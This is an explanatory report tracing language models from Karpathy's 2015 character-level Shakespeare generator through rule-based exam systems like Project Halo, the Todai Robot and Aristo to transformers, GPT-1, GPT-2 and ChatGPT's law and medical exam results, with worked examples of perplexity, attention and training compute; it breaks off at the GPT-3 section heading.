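# How language models went from toy text generators to passing university examinations in about seven years

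## What is a language model, and which seven years are meant?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. To generate text, it picks a next piece according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process on the longer text. Researchers have built such models for decades. Those now called large language models are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers. They became far more capable within a few years.

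Two results show how far language models advanced between 2015 and early 2023. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Andrej Karpathy trained a small network on the works of Shakespeare for a few hours. Its output had speakers' names, line breaks and old-fashioned vocabulary, but made hardly any sense. One complete speech reads, "Well, your wit is in the care of side and that." In the winter of 2022–23, academics tested ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had released in November 2022, on examination questions. *ChatGPT Goes to Law School* (Choi, Hickman and colleagues, 2023) reported that it earned a low but passing grade in four law school courses. *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023) found that it scored at or near the pass mark on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Karpathy's network and the model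 behind ChatGPT both began by learning to predict the next piece of a text.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Those pieces of text are called tokens. In Karpathy's network each token was a single character, but most later models use words and parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its collection of 16.2 billion words came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

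The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

Gundersen notes in *A History of Large Language Models* that this formula contains very little linguistics. It has no nouns, verbs or rules of grammar, and a linguist forty years ago could reasonably have doubted that it would lead anywhere. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine the probabilities. One of Karpathy's networks had about 3.5 million parameters, while GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion.

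To measure how well a model predicts, researchers take a text that was not in its training data and look up the probability that the model gave to each token that really came next. The negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the tokens, is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that the vocabulary has only four words, and that after "I really like" a model gives them these probabilities:

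| Next word | Probability | Loss if this word comes next | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| chocolate | 0.50 | 0.69 | 2 |
| music | 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| rain | 0.20 | 1.61 | 5 |
| Tuesdays | 0.05 | 3.00 | 20 |

The true next word is "chocolate", so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely words. A model that gave each word an equal probability of 0.25 would have a perplexity of 4. If the sentence had ended in "Tuesdays", the perplexity would have been 20, much worse than guessing at random, because the loss rises steeply as the probability of the true word approaches zero. For longer texts, the loss is averaged over the words. A model that gives one true word a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.05 has a loss of 1.84 and a perplexity of 6.3.

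In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured GPT-3's perplexity on the Penn Tree Bank, an old and widely used collection of text, at 20.5. The previous best for a model with no training on that task was 35.8. Perplexities are comparable only when they are measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Kaplan and colleagues warn that some constants in their formulas depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning.

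A good predictor of text can be useful in an examination because some predictions require knowledge or calculation. *Scaling paradigms for large language models*, a lecture by Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives examples. To predict the word after "The capital of Azerbaijan is", a model needs a fact, and to predict the number at the end of a line in an arithmetic answer key, it needs to add. Ordinary text contains millions of such cases, mixed in with a much larger number that require only grammar or familiarity with common phrases.

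### Training, before and after

Training starts from random parameters. Karpathy illustrates it with the word "hello" and the four-letter alphabet h, e, l, o. After the letter h, the untrained network gives the four letters scores of 1.0, 2.2, −3.0 and 4.1, respectively. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The correct next letter, e, gets a probability of 12.5%, which gives a loss of 2.08.

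The backpropagation algorithm then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and the training program moves each parameter slightly in that direction. On the next attempt, the score for e might be 2.3 instead of 2.2. Even if the other three scores stayed the same, the probability of e would rise to 13.6% and the loss would fall to 1.99. The program repeats this step many times over a large body of text, and the small gains accumulate. Nobody has to label the text, because the next letter in it is the right answer at every position. The network also needs context. In "hello", the first l is followed by another l and the second by o, so a network that used only the latest letter could never be sure which comes next.

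This stage is called pretraining when the text is large and general. It produces a model that continues documents, so when given a page of exam questions, the model may well add another question instead of answering them. In post-training, developers turn it into a model that answers by training it further on instructions with good responses, on human preferences between responses, or on problems whose solutions a program can check. Kung and colleagues describe ChatGPT as a GPT-3.5 model trained further with supervised and reinforcement learning of this sort.

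According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar view in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that the many methods of modern AI are mostly ways of using what comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, and he proposes perplexity as a measure that all developers could share.

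How well a model predicts text is an incomplete guide to how well it will do in examinations. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the measure covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". In the figures that OpenAI published with the proposal, GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Mowshowitz credits nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and to models trained to reason at length. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample was small. But if the figures are even roughly right, a chatbot's examination scores can rise a good deal while its underlying model barely improves at predicting text.

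### How much arithmetic a training run takes

Training repeats much the same arithmetic for every token, so its total cost is easy to estimate:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Kaplan and colleagues get the six by counting operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, because the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as many, which adds four. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³ because they use a more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine that performed a thousand trillion operations every second would need about ten years.

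The rule is an approximation that leaves out part of the computation that relates tokens to one another. Brown and colleagues estimated that this part is typically less than a tenth of the total for the models they analysed. If a network uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count.

Model size and training data count equally in the formula, so the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how much compute a model needs. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example from the European Commission: a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10²² operations, as the formula predicts. It has about a forty-sixth of GPT-3's parameters but used nearly a quarter as much compute, because it trained on eleven times as many tokens.

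At the other end of the scale, Karpathy trained a 3.5-million-parameter network on about a million characters of essays. One pass through that text would take about 2 × 10¹³ operations. GPT-3's training run took more than a hundred million times as many operations as a hundred such passes would.

### Where the seven years begin and end

Karpathy's post is dated 21 May 2015. The law school paper by Choi and colleagues is dated 23 January 2023, and the medical study by Kung and colleagues followed on 9 February. The toy generator therefore came a little over seven and a half years before the examination studies.

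Choosing other endpoints can change the length of the period. OpenAI published GPT-1, the first of its GPT models, in June 2018 and released GPT-5 about seven years later, in the summer of 2025. Wei also dates the deliberate scaling-up of next-word prediction from 2018. But in the same lecture, Wei draws a contrast over five years, between 2019, when models could "barely write a coherent paragraph", and 2024, when they could write an essay on almost anything.

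The seven years run from May 2015 to the winter of 2022–23, and this report also covers the period from then to the end of 2026. It starts in 2015 because the network from that year was a toy. GPT-1, from 2018, already had the transformer design that its successors share, so a history that began there would miss the move to that design, which was one of the main changes.

These endpoints make progress look somewhat faster than it was. The gap between the best systems of 2015 and those of 2023 was large, but smaller than the gap between Karpathy's imitation Shakespeare and a pass in law school exams. Karpathy's network was one person's demonstration, meant partly to teach and partly to amuse, while ChatGPT was the product of a well-funded company. Goodwin (2016) recalls being "somewhat underwhelmed" on first reading Karpathy's post, because much of the sample text seemed little better than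 the output of a Markov chain, a far simpler model that looks only at the last few characters. Work on language models also began well before 2015. Gundersen traces the statistical approach to Andrey Markov's 1913 analysis of Pushkin, and dates the first landmark in neural language modelling to 2003.

### Three kinds of examination

"Examination" is a loose word too, and accounts of what AI can pass often run entrance tests, course examinations and licensing tests together.

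University entrance tests, such as the American SAT, help universities choose among applicants. They generally have no pass mark, and a score means little except in comparison with other candidates' scores. Well before ChatGPT, Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 374 SAT analogy questions, and it got about two thirds of them right.

University course examinations test what one teacher has taught in one course, and that teacher usually grades them. The law school study used examinations of this kind in constitutional law, employee benefits, taxation and torts, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Four Professors Reflect on their Globally Reported ChatGPT Experiment*. Jonathan Choi mixed ChatGPT's answers with those of real students, and three colleagues graded them without knowing which were which. ChatGPT averaged a C+ over 95 multiple-choice and 12 essay questions. TaxProf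 Blog's *ChatGPT Gets C+ Grade On Four Minnesota Law School Exams* (2023) covered the result, and the same day the blog also reported a B to B− on an MBA examination at Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania.

Professional licensing tests help determine who may practise. The medical test has three steps, and its pass mark is around 60% but varies from year to year. Medical students usually take Step 1 after two years of study and the main Step 2 test in their fourth year, while Step 3 is for doctors who have begun postgraduate training. Students therefore take much of the test, but it is a national test that no university sets.

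The medical result is the weaker of the two. When Kung and colleagues gave ChatGPT the multiple-choice questions in their original wording and excluded answers too vague to mark, it scored between 55.8% and 61.3%, depending on the exam step. With those answers counted, all three scores fell below 60%. A second study from the same winter, *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)?*, found scores between 42% and 64.4% on four sets of practice questions. Later writers have tended to drop the qualifier "or near". *Advancements in AI Medical Education*, for example, describes ChatGPT as "performing at the passing threshold". The claim that a language model could pass university examinations in the winter of 2022–23 therefore rests on the course exams in law and business.

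## What could text generators and exam-taking programs do before large language models?

Until the late 2010s, generating text and answering exam questions were largely separate lines of research. Text generators learned from raw text and could imitate it, but they could not usefully answer questions about it. Exam programs depended on facts, rules and procedures that specialists had prepared, usually for one subject at a time.

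### Counting letters and words

The simplest text generators work from counts. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) used counts to imitate English with 27 symbols, the letters and the space. Picking symbols at random with equal probability gave strings such as "FOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Picking each letter according to how often it follows the one before gave "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE ST BE", which is mostly pronounceable and contains a few real words. Anyone can make such a sample by choosing a random letter in a book, turning to another page, reading until that letter appears, writing down the letter after it, and repeating with that new letter.

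An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. Its probabilities are simple fractions:

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{times the context came before this token}}{\text{times the context came before any token}}$$

Suppose that the whole training text is "the dog saw the cat and the cat saw the bird". With one word of context, the counts give this model:

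| Previous word | Possible next words |
|---|---|
| the | cat (0.5), dog (0.25), bird (0.25) |
| cat | and (0.5), saw (0.5) |
| dog | saw (1) |
| saw | the (1) |
| and | the (1) |

Starting from "the", the model might randomly produce "the dog saw the cat and the bird", a new and sensible sentence. Multiplying the probabilities of each word choice gives 1/64. But "the cat saw the cat saw the cat" has a probability of 1/32, twice as high, because the model picks each word based only on the one before it.

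A longer context would prevent this, but the training text soon has too few examples of each context. With three words of context, every context in the example occurs only once, so the model can only repeat its training text. It has no counts at all for a context that isn't in that text. Adding more text only postpones the problem, because there are so many possible contexts. Ten letters from Shannon's alphabet can form about 206 trillion. Three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 can form about 127 trillion, more than four hundred times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training run. Most of these combinations never occur in real English, but new text is still full of contexts that the training text lacks. Shannon described a related difficulty in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), warning that estimates of how predictable English is become more "erratic and uncertain" over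 longer stretches of text and depend more on the kind of text.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network replaces the table of counts with a running summary of what it has read. The summary, called the hidden state, is a list of numbers that starts at zero. At each step the network combines the old state with the current token to get a new state, and from the new state it calculates a score for every possible next token. Karpathy gives the simplest version:

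$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + W_{xh}\,x_t), \qquad y_t = W_{hy}\,h_t$$

Here *x* is the current token, *h* is the state and *y* is the list of scores. The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. The three grids of numbers marked *W* are the parameters, and the network uses the same three at every step. Karpathy's illustration with the word "hello" has a state of three numbers and an alphabet of four letters, which makes 33 parameters. That number stays the same however long the text is, whereas an n-gram table grows quickly as the context gets longer.

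A state of one number is enough to show how context carries forward. Suppose the state starts at 0, and each step halves it, adds 0 for h, −1 for e or 1 for l, and then applies tanh. As the network reads "hell", the state is 0 after the h, −0.76 after the e, 0.55 after the first l and 0.86 after the second. The two l's produce different states, so the network can tell them apart.

In this example, each step at least halves the effect of earlier letters, so less than a thousandth of a letter's effect remains after ten steps. Karpathy therefore used a more elaborate recurrent network in his experiments, the LSTM (long short-term memory). It has a separate store of numbers, with adjustable gates that control what enters the store, what stays there and what affects the output. Information can last for many more steps in this store.

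A recurrent network has to fit everything it retains into its state, and doubling the size of the state roughly quadruples the arithmetic at each step. In 2015 Karpathy thought the most interesting new idea in network design was attention, which lets a network look up stored items directly. Two years later attention became the core of the transformer, which makes better use of training compute than the LSTM.

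### What Karpathy's networks learned

Karpathy published his code, char-rnn, along with the samples. The Shakespeare network had three layers of 512 units and was trained on 4.4 megabytes of text. He trained the Wikipedia LSTMs overnight on 96 megabytes. In the largest experiment, he trained networks of about 10 million parameters for a few days on 474 megabytes of source code from the Linux project.

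All of them imitated the form of their training text well. The Shakespeare network spelled most words correctly, though it had no list of words. The Wikipedia samples had headings, lists and links in the site's own markup, with matching brackets. The Linux samples looked like real code at first glance, with tidy indentation and comments, and one began with the text of a standard software licence.

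The content was weaker. In one Wikipedia sample an emperor travels back to "Antioch, Perth", and the web addresses were made up. The code used undeclared variables and in one place tested whether a variable was equal to itself. When Karpathy and a colleague trained a network on an algebraic geometry book, it began a proof but ended it as a lemma. Karpathy attributed this to distance, because by the end of the passage the network had lost track of how it began. He added that larger and better models made fewer such mistakes.

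These skills appeared in an order that fits that explanation. Karpathy sampled text from a network at intervals while it trained on *War and Peace*. After 100 rounds, it produced jumbled letters with spaces. By round 500 it could spell short, common words such as "we" and "his", and by about round 2,000 it produced longer words, names and quotation marks. Themes that ran over several words came much later.

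In *The unreasonable effectiveness of Character-level Language Models*, Goldberg replied that many readers admired Karpathy's post for the wrong reasons. He trained a plain n-gram model on the same Shakespeare file, using about 30 lines of code that only count and divide. The output already read like English with four letters of context, and Goldberg judged it on a par with Karpathy's samples with seven or ten.

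That was a judgement by eye, and the n-gram model had an advantage. Many ten-letter contexts in the 4.4-million-character file have only one continuation, so much of the model's output is probably short pieces of real Shakespeare. Still, the reply shows that convincing mock Shakespeare is weak evidence that a model has learned anything beyond local letter statistics.

The Linux code did impress Goldberg. His own n-gram model produced junk with ten characters of context and did quite well with twenty, but it still fell far short of keeping brackets and indentation in order. A closing bracket can come hundreds of characters after the opening one, which is beyond the context an n-gram model can use. Goldberg conceded that he would have had to design a bracket counter himself, while the LSTM seemed to have learned the equivalent from the text. Karpathy found some direct evidence of such learning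 in his networks, where he could interpret the role of about 5% of the LSTM's cells, including one that was active inside quotation marks although nobody had programmed it to be.

### Chemistry as a set of logical rules

Project Halo tried to answer chemistry questions using logic. It was sponsored by Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new scientific questions and explain its answers. In a pilot that began in 2002, three teams had four months to turn 70 pages of a chemistry textbook into formal rules. The pilot's test was modelled on Advanced Placement (AP) examinations, which test American school pupils on first-year university material.

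A program answered a question by looking for a chain of rules that led from the given facts to the unknown. One question gave an acid's concentration as 0.2 and its pH as 3, and asked for its dissociation constant, a measure of its strength. One rule converts the pH to a hydrogen ion concentration of 0.001. Another squares that number and divides the result by the acid's concentration, which gives 0.000005. The program could then print the chain of rules as its explanation.

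The pilot systems correctly answered between 30% and 50% of the questions (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010, *Project Halo Update*). But specialists had translated every question into logic by hand, and writing the rules had cost around $10,000 per textbook page. Some failures look odd to a human. For example, all three systems did badly when asked how the 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of the formula, because they had the relevant facts but no procedure for comparing them.

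The project's next system, AURA, let scientists enter the knowledge themselves as diagrams of linked concepts. Users asked questions in a simplified form of English. In chemistry, AURA scored 73% on questions the developers had seen in advance but 18% on new ones, partly because the chemist had tuned the knowledge too closely to the known questions. In biology, it scored 47% on new questions, and a team of three biologists later raised that to 75%. However, the biology material covered only 44 pages, and the first expert had spent about 600 hours on it, or nearly 14 hours a page. Covering a whole textbook at that rate would be a very large project, and none of the work would carry over to history or law.

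### The Todai Robot and its separate solvers

Japan's Todai Robot project covered the whole range of school subjects. Todai is short for the University of Tokyo, and the "robot" was software. The National Institute of Informatics started the project in 2011 and aimed for the software to score highly on the national university admissions test by 2016 and pass the University of Tokyo's own entrance examination in 2021.

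The main obstacle was turning a question's wording into something a computer could calculate. In NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), Yusuke Miyao, one of the project's leaders, gives a primary school example: how long does a factory that builds 3 cars a day need to build 12? He says this is far harder for a computer than an integral, because the computer has no concept of a car or a factory and so cannot work out which calculation to do.

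Each subject required a different method. For mathematics, the software turned the question into formulas and passed them to an algebra program. For physics, it simulated the situation in the question, such as a weight on a spring, and chose the option closest to the outcome. History questions often asked which of several statements was true, so the software had to determine whether a statement followed from a sentence in a textbook or encyclopedia. If the source dated a government to 1185, for example, the software had to match that date to "the 12th century" in the statement.

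Even within one subject, the tools could handle only some kinds of problems. Fujitsu (2016), a partner in the project, explains that the algebra program worked on equations and inequalities between polynomials. It couldn't handle sines and cosines directly, and the software left some questions blank until the team found a way to convert them.

The Todai Robot took a mock version of the admissions test in 2016. The marks below are from the National Institute of Informatics' *センター試験模試 6 科目で偏差値 50 以上* (2016). The deviation value compares a mark with those of the human candidates, where 50 is the average and every 10 points is one standard deviation.

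| Subject | Full marks | National average | Todai Robot | Deviation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 200 | 96.8 | 96 | 49.7 |
| Mathematics IA | 100 | 54.4 | 70 | 57.8 |
| Mathematics IIB | 100 | 46.5 | 59 | 55.5 |
| English, written | 200 | 92.9 | 95 | 50.5 |
| English, listening | 50 | 26.3 | 14 | 36.2 |
| Physics | 100 | 45.8 | 62 | 59.0 |
| Japanese history | 100 | 47.3 | 52 | 52.9 |
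| World history | 100 | 44.8 | 77 | 66.3 |

The software scored 525 out of 950 in total, a deviation value of 57.1. A human applicant with that result would have had at least an 80% chance of admission to some course at 535 of Japan's 756 universities. On a mock version of the University of Tokyo's own mathematics exam for science applicants, the software solved four of six problems completely, with no human help once it had the text. It scored 80 out of 120, while the average candidate scored 30.8.

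These were strong results for 2016, but they overstate what the software could do on its own. People had converted the physics questions into machine-readable form and corrected parts of the conversion in the two admissions-test mathematics papers. Without those corrections, the software would have scored 43 on each, below the national average. The Todai Robot was also several programs. Different groups of universities and companies entered different subjects, and the best result in each counted as the robot's. Ten years later, a single general model, Claude Opus 5.5, answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions that a reporter gave it from South Korea's entrance test (Jung, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026).

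In November 2016, the team gave up its goal of getting the software into the University of Tokyo, after the overall result had hardly changed in a year. The Japan Times (2016) quoted the project's director, Noriko Arai, as saying that AI was bad at questions that require it to "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum". The marks support this, since the software was only average in Japanese and written English. On the university's mock history paper, it got 3 marks out of 20 for the long essay, though the human average was only 4.6.

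### Aristo and the arrival of pretrained models

The Allen Institute for AI started the Aristo project in 2014 to answer school science questions. At first the program got fewer than half of the fourth-grade multiple-choice questions right. Its best-known target was the New York Regents science examination for eighth grade, which pupils take at about 14. The best score in 2016 was 59.3%, according to *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019). Aristo had reached 91.6% by 2019.

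The 2019 version of Aristo combined eight solvers that rated the answer options independently. One searched a collection of texts for a sentence containing both the question and an option. Another measured how often words from the question and the option appeared near each other. A third looked for a chain of simple facts linking the question to an option. The team had developed such methods over several years, but they were not enough to bring Aristo's score close to 90%.

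Most of the late jump came from two solvers that used BERT and RoBERTa, networks that Google and Facebook had pretrained on large bodies of text. Both had learned to fill in missing words, a task similar to predicting the next word. Aristo's developers trained them further, first on general reading comprehension questions and then on science questions, without having to write rules about topics such as melting or planetary orbits. For each answer option, the solver gave the network some retrieved sentences, the question and the option, and the network returned a score.

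Aristo's score of 91.6%, or 109 of 119 test questions, is sound, but it covers only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, which make up about a quarter of the examination. Clark and colleagues checked for some obvious shortcuts. Aristo did just as well on later examinations that were not in their data. When they hid the questions and left only the answer options, a retrained version scored 38% across all their test sets, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

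Aristo could fail even when its search had found the answer. Asked roughly how long the Moon takes to go round the Earth, it retrieved several sentences that gave 27.3 days, but chose 365 days over 30. It scored 6% on a simple counting test, well below chance. Of 30 wrong answers the team examined, 17 were to questions for which the search had found no supporting sentence. Another eight required understanding a scenario set out in the question, such as identifying the independent variable in an experiment with garlic and fungus.

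The Todai Robot's English team saw a similar jump after the wider project had dropped its goal. In 2016 the software scored 95 out of 200 on the written English mock. On the real 2019 paper, XLNet, another pretrained network, scored 154 after further training on exam questions, according to the National Institute of Informatics' *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*. The papers were different, so the gain is only approximate. Methods built for particular question types added another 31 points, bringing the total to 185. For the task of spotting a sentence that doesn't belong in a passage, the team generated a large set of practice problems by shuffling ordinary text. For pronunciation questions, the program looked up the words in a dictionary instead of using a neural network.

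## What changed between the transformer and GPT-3?

BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, the pretrained networks behind the late jumps in Aristo's and the Todai Robot's scores, are all transformers. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced this design in *Attention Is All You Need* to translate between languages. OpenAI then used it to build three language models in just under two years. The design hardly changed from GPT-1 to GPT-3, but training compute rose about three thousandfold. By 2020 a single model could attempt a test in almost any subject after reading a few solved examples.

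### How attention works

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in its input and updates these lists layer by layer. Attention moves information between the lists. Gundersen points out that attention predates 2017. Earlier translation systems had mostly added it to a recurrent network, and Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part.

To continue the sentence "Dogs bark because they" well, a model has to connect "they" with "dogs". The model multiplies the numbers representing each word by three grids of parameters, which gives every word a query, a key and a value. The names suggest a catalogue search, where the query is the search term, the keys are the labels on the items and the values are their contents.

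Suppose that the query for "they" is (2, 1). The network multiplies it by each key, number by number, and adds the products. The key for "dogs" is also (2, 1), so the total is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1, or 5. Each key here has two numbers, so the network divides each total by √2, or about 1.41. The softmax then turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

| Word | Key | Query times key | Divided by √2 | Weight | Value |
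|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (2, 1) | 5 | 3.54 | 0.83 | (1, 0) |
| bark | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.05 | (0, 1) |
| because | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | (0, 0) |
| they | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 0.10 | (0, 0) |

Finally, the network multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up, which gives (0.83, 0.05). This result, which comes almost entirely from "dogs", goes into the list of numbers at "they". One formula covers the calculation for all the words together, with the queries, keys and values stacked in the grids *Q*, *K* and *V*:

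$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key. Long keys can produce very large totals, and the softmax would then put nearly all the weight on one word. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this made training harder, so they added the division.

The numbers in the example are invented. In a real model, backpropagation sets the three grids along with all the other parameters, and nobody has to program the rule that a pronoun refers to a noun. Each layer of the translation model ran eight such searches in parallel, each with its own grids, and then passed each word's numbers through a small ordinary network. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The model also adds numbers that encode each word's position, because a weighted sum comes out the same in any order. Without them, the model would treat "dogs chase cats" and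 "cats chase dogs" the same.

### Why the design suits graphics processors

A language model must not see the token it is supposed to predict, so during training the program sets the attention score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. Because the training text already contains every word, the network can then predict "bark" from "Dogs", "because" from "Dogs bark" and "they" from "Dogs bark because" in one pass.

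A recurrent network processes text one token at a time because its state after each token depends on its state after the previous one, so a thousand tokens take a thousand consecutive steps. In a transformer, the number of consecutive steps depends on the number of layers, however long the text is. Graphics processors (GPUs) can do thousands of multiplications at the same time, but only if none of them needs the result of another. Training a recurrent network on many texts at once uses more of that capacity, but if the texts are long, the GPU soon runs out of memory.

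Attention also shortens the path between distant words. In a recurrent network, information from the first token has to survive 999 updates to affect the state at the thousandth, while in a transformer it gets there in one step. Karpathy had blamed such distances for his network's muddled proof.

A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the arithmetic in the attention step. This hardly matters for single sentences. By Vaswani and colleagues' rough formulas, a 50-token sentence with 512 numbers per token takes about a tenth as much arithmetic in an attention layer as in a recurrent one. The transformer's speed advantage over recurrent networks applies to training. When generating text, it still produces one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before.

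The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. It scored 41.8 on English-to-French translation using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system the paper listed, a combination of several networks, scored 41.3 and took about fifty times as much compute to train.

### Three models in two years

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, and Brown and colleagues described GPT-3.

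| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2018 | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | Over 7,000 unpublished books | 8 million web pages (40 gigabytes) | Web pages, books and Wikipedia (about 500 billion tokens, of which training sampled 300 billion) |
| Training compute (operations) | About 10²⁰ | A few times 10²¹ | 3.14 × 10²³ |
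| Context length (tokens) | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |

The first two compute figures are estimates. GPT-1 was trained on roughly a billion words of books, with 100 passes through them, so the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 10²⁰ operations. For GPT-2, Brown and colleagues say only that training took "tens of petaflop/s-days", and one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

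### GPT-1: pretrain once, then adjust for each task

Radford and colleagues trained GPT-1 to predict text from books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. They then fine-tuned it separately for each task by training it further on labelled examples. Three passes through the examples were usually enough. The only new parameters were those for one output layer and a few marker tokens.

GPT-1 needed every task written as a single run of text. For a multiple-choice question, the program joined each option to the passage and the question, and the network scored each combination, much as in Aristo. On RACE, a collection of reading questions from middle and high school English exams, GPT-1 got 59.0% right, compared with the previous best of 53.3%. It also beat the previous best on eight of the other eleven datasets.

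Pretraining accounted for most of the improvement. When the team trained the same network on the labelled examples alone, its average score on eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. When they kept the pretraining but replaced the transformer with an LSTM, the score fell only to 69.1. Even that smaller drop may overstate the transformer's advantage, because the transformer had twelve layers and the LSTM had one.

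The team also tried some tasks with no fine-tuning. To judge whether a review was favourable, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Performance on these tasks rose steadily during pretraining.

### GPT-2: tasks with no training of their own

GPT-2 made that side experiment the main one. It had 13 times as many parameters as GPT-1 and was trained on far more varied text. OpenAI collected web pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site, and kept only those whose links had at least three points from other users. This was an easy way to tell that somebody had likely found the page worth reading.

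Radford and colleagues wrote each task as a text whose natural continuation would be the answer, without fine-tuning the model. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article. Without that hint, the summary score fell by 6.4 points. For translation, they listed pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, and ended with an English sentence and an equals sign.

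Most of the results were poor. The summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 got 4.1% right. The smallest of the four models in the study got no more than 1%, so size helped. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count. GPT-2 could also translate French into English, though not well, after training on only about 10 megabytes of French that the team's filter for non-English pages had missed. Its best result was on questions about a passage, where it matched or beat three of four older systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples.

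GPT-2's writing attracted more attention than its test scores. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presented samples that stayed coherent for a page or more, whereas Karpathy's network had rarely made sense for a whole sentence. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It had picked the samples by hand. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of the attempts were reasonable, but on technical subjects the model could do badly. It repeated itself, sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and changed the subject abruptly.

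### Why prediction teaches facts and procedures

GPT-2 was trained only to predict text, but it gained some ability to answer questions and translate because these skills help with prediction. For example, a biology textbook might contain the sentence "Plants make sugar in structures called chloroplasts." A model that has learned only grammar and the general style of such books might give the last word a probability of 0.05, since many plural nouns would fit, for a loss of 3.00. A model that has also learned the fact might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Better grammar can't reduce the loss that far, so training pushes the parameters towards encoding the fact.

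Training on varied text favours learning a fact over memorising an exact sentence. For example, the fact that plants make sugar in chloroplasts appears in encyclopedias, lecture notes and quiz answers, in different words each time. Parameters that link plants, sugar and chloroplasts lower the loss on all of these texts, while memorising one sentence lowers it only where that sentence appears.

Predicting text can also teach a model procedures, such as translation. Radford and colleagues found many passages in GPT-2's training pages that happened to contain translations. In one, a man says that he hates the word "perfume" and that it is somewhat better in French, and the next word is "parfum". A model that can translate will predict that word better than one that can't. Answers to questions are made of tokens like any other part of a text, so a model that predicted text perfectly would also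 predict the answers in it perfectly. It was unclear whether training could get a model anywhere near that point. In the team's early experiments, models learned tasks this way much more slowly than from labelled examples.

One reason is that exam skills affect very few tokens. Wei illustrates this with invented weights that make mathematical ability one ten-thousandth of a model's overall accuracy at predicting the next word. He also suggests, in an explanation he calls "hand-wavy", that small models have little room for rare facts, while larger ones can store them.

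A model can also learn wrong associations. When asked for the largest US state by land mass, GPT-2 answered California, the most populous state, instead of Alaska, and assigned that answer a probability of 59%.

### GPT-3: examples in the input

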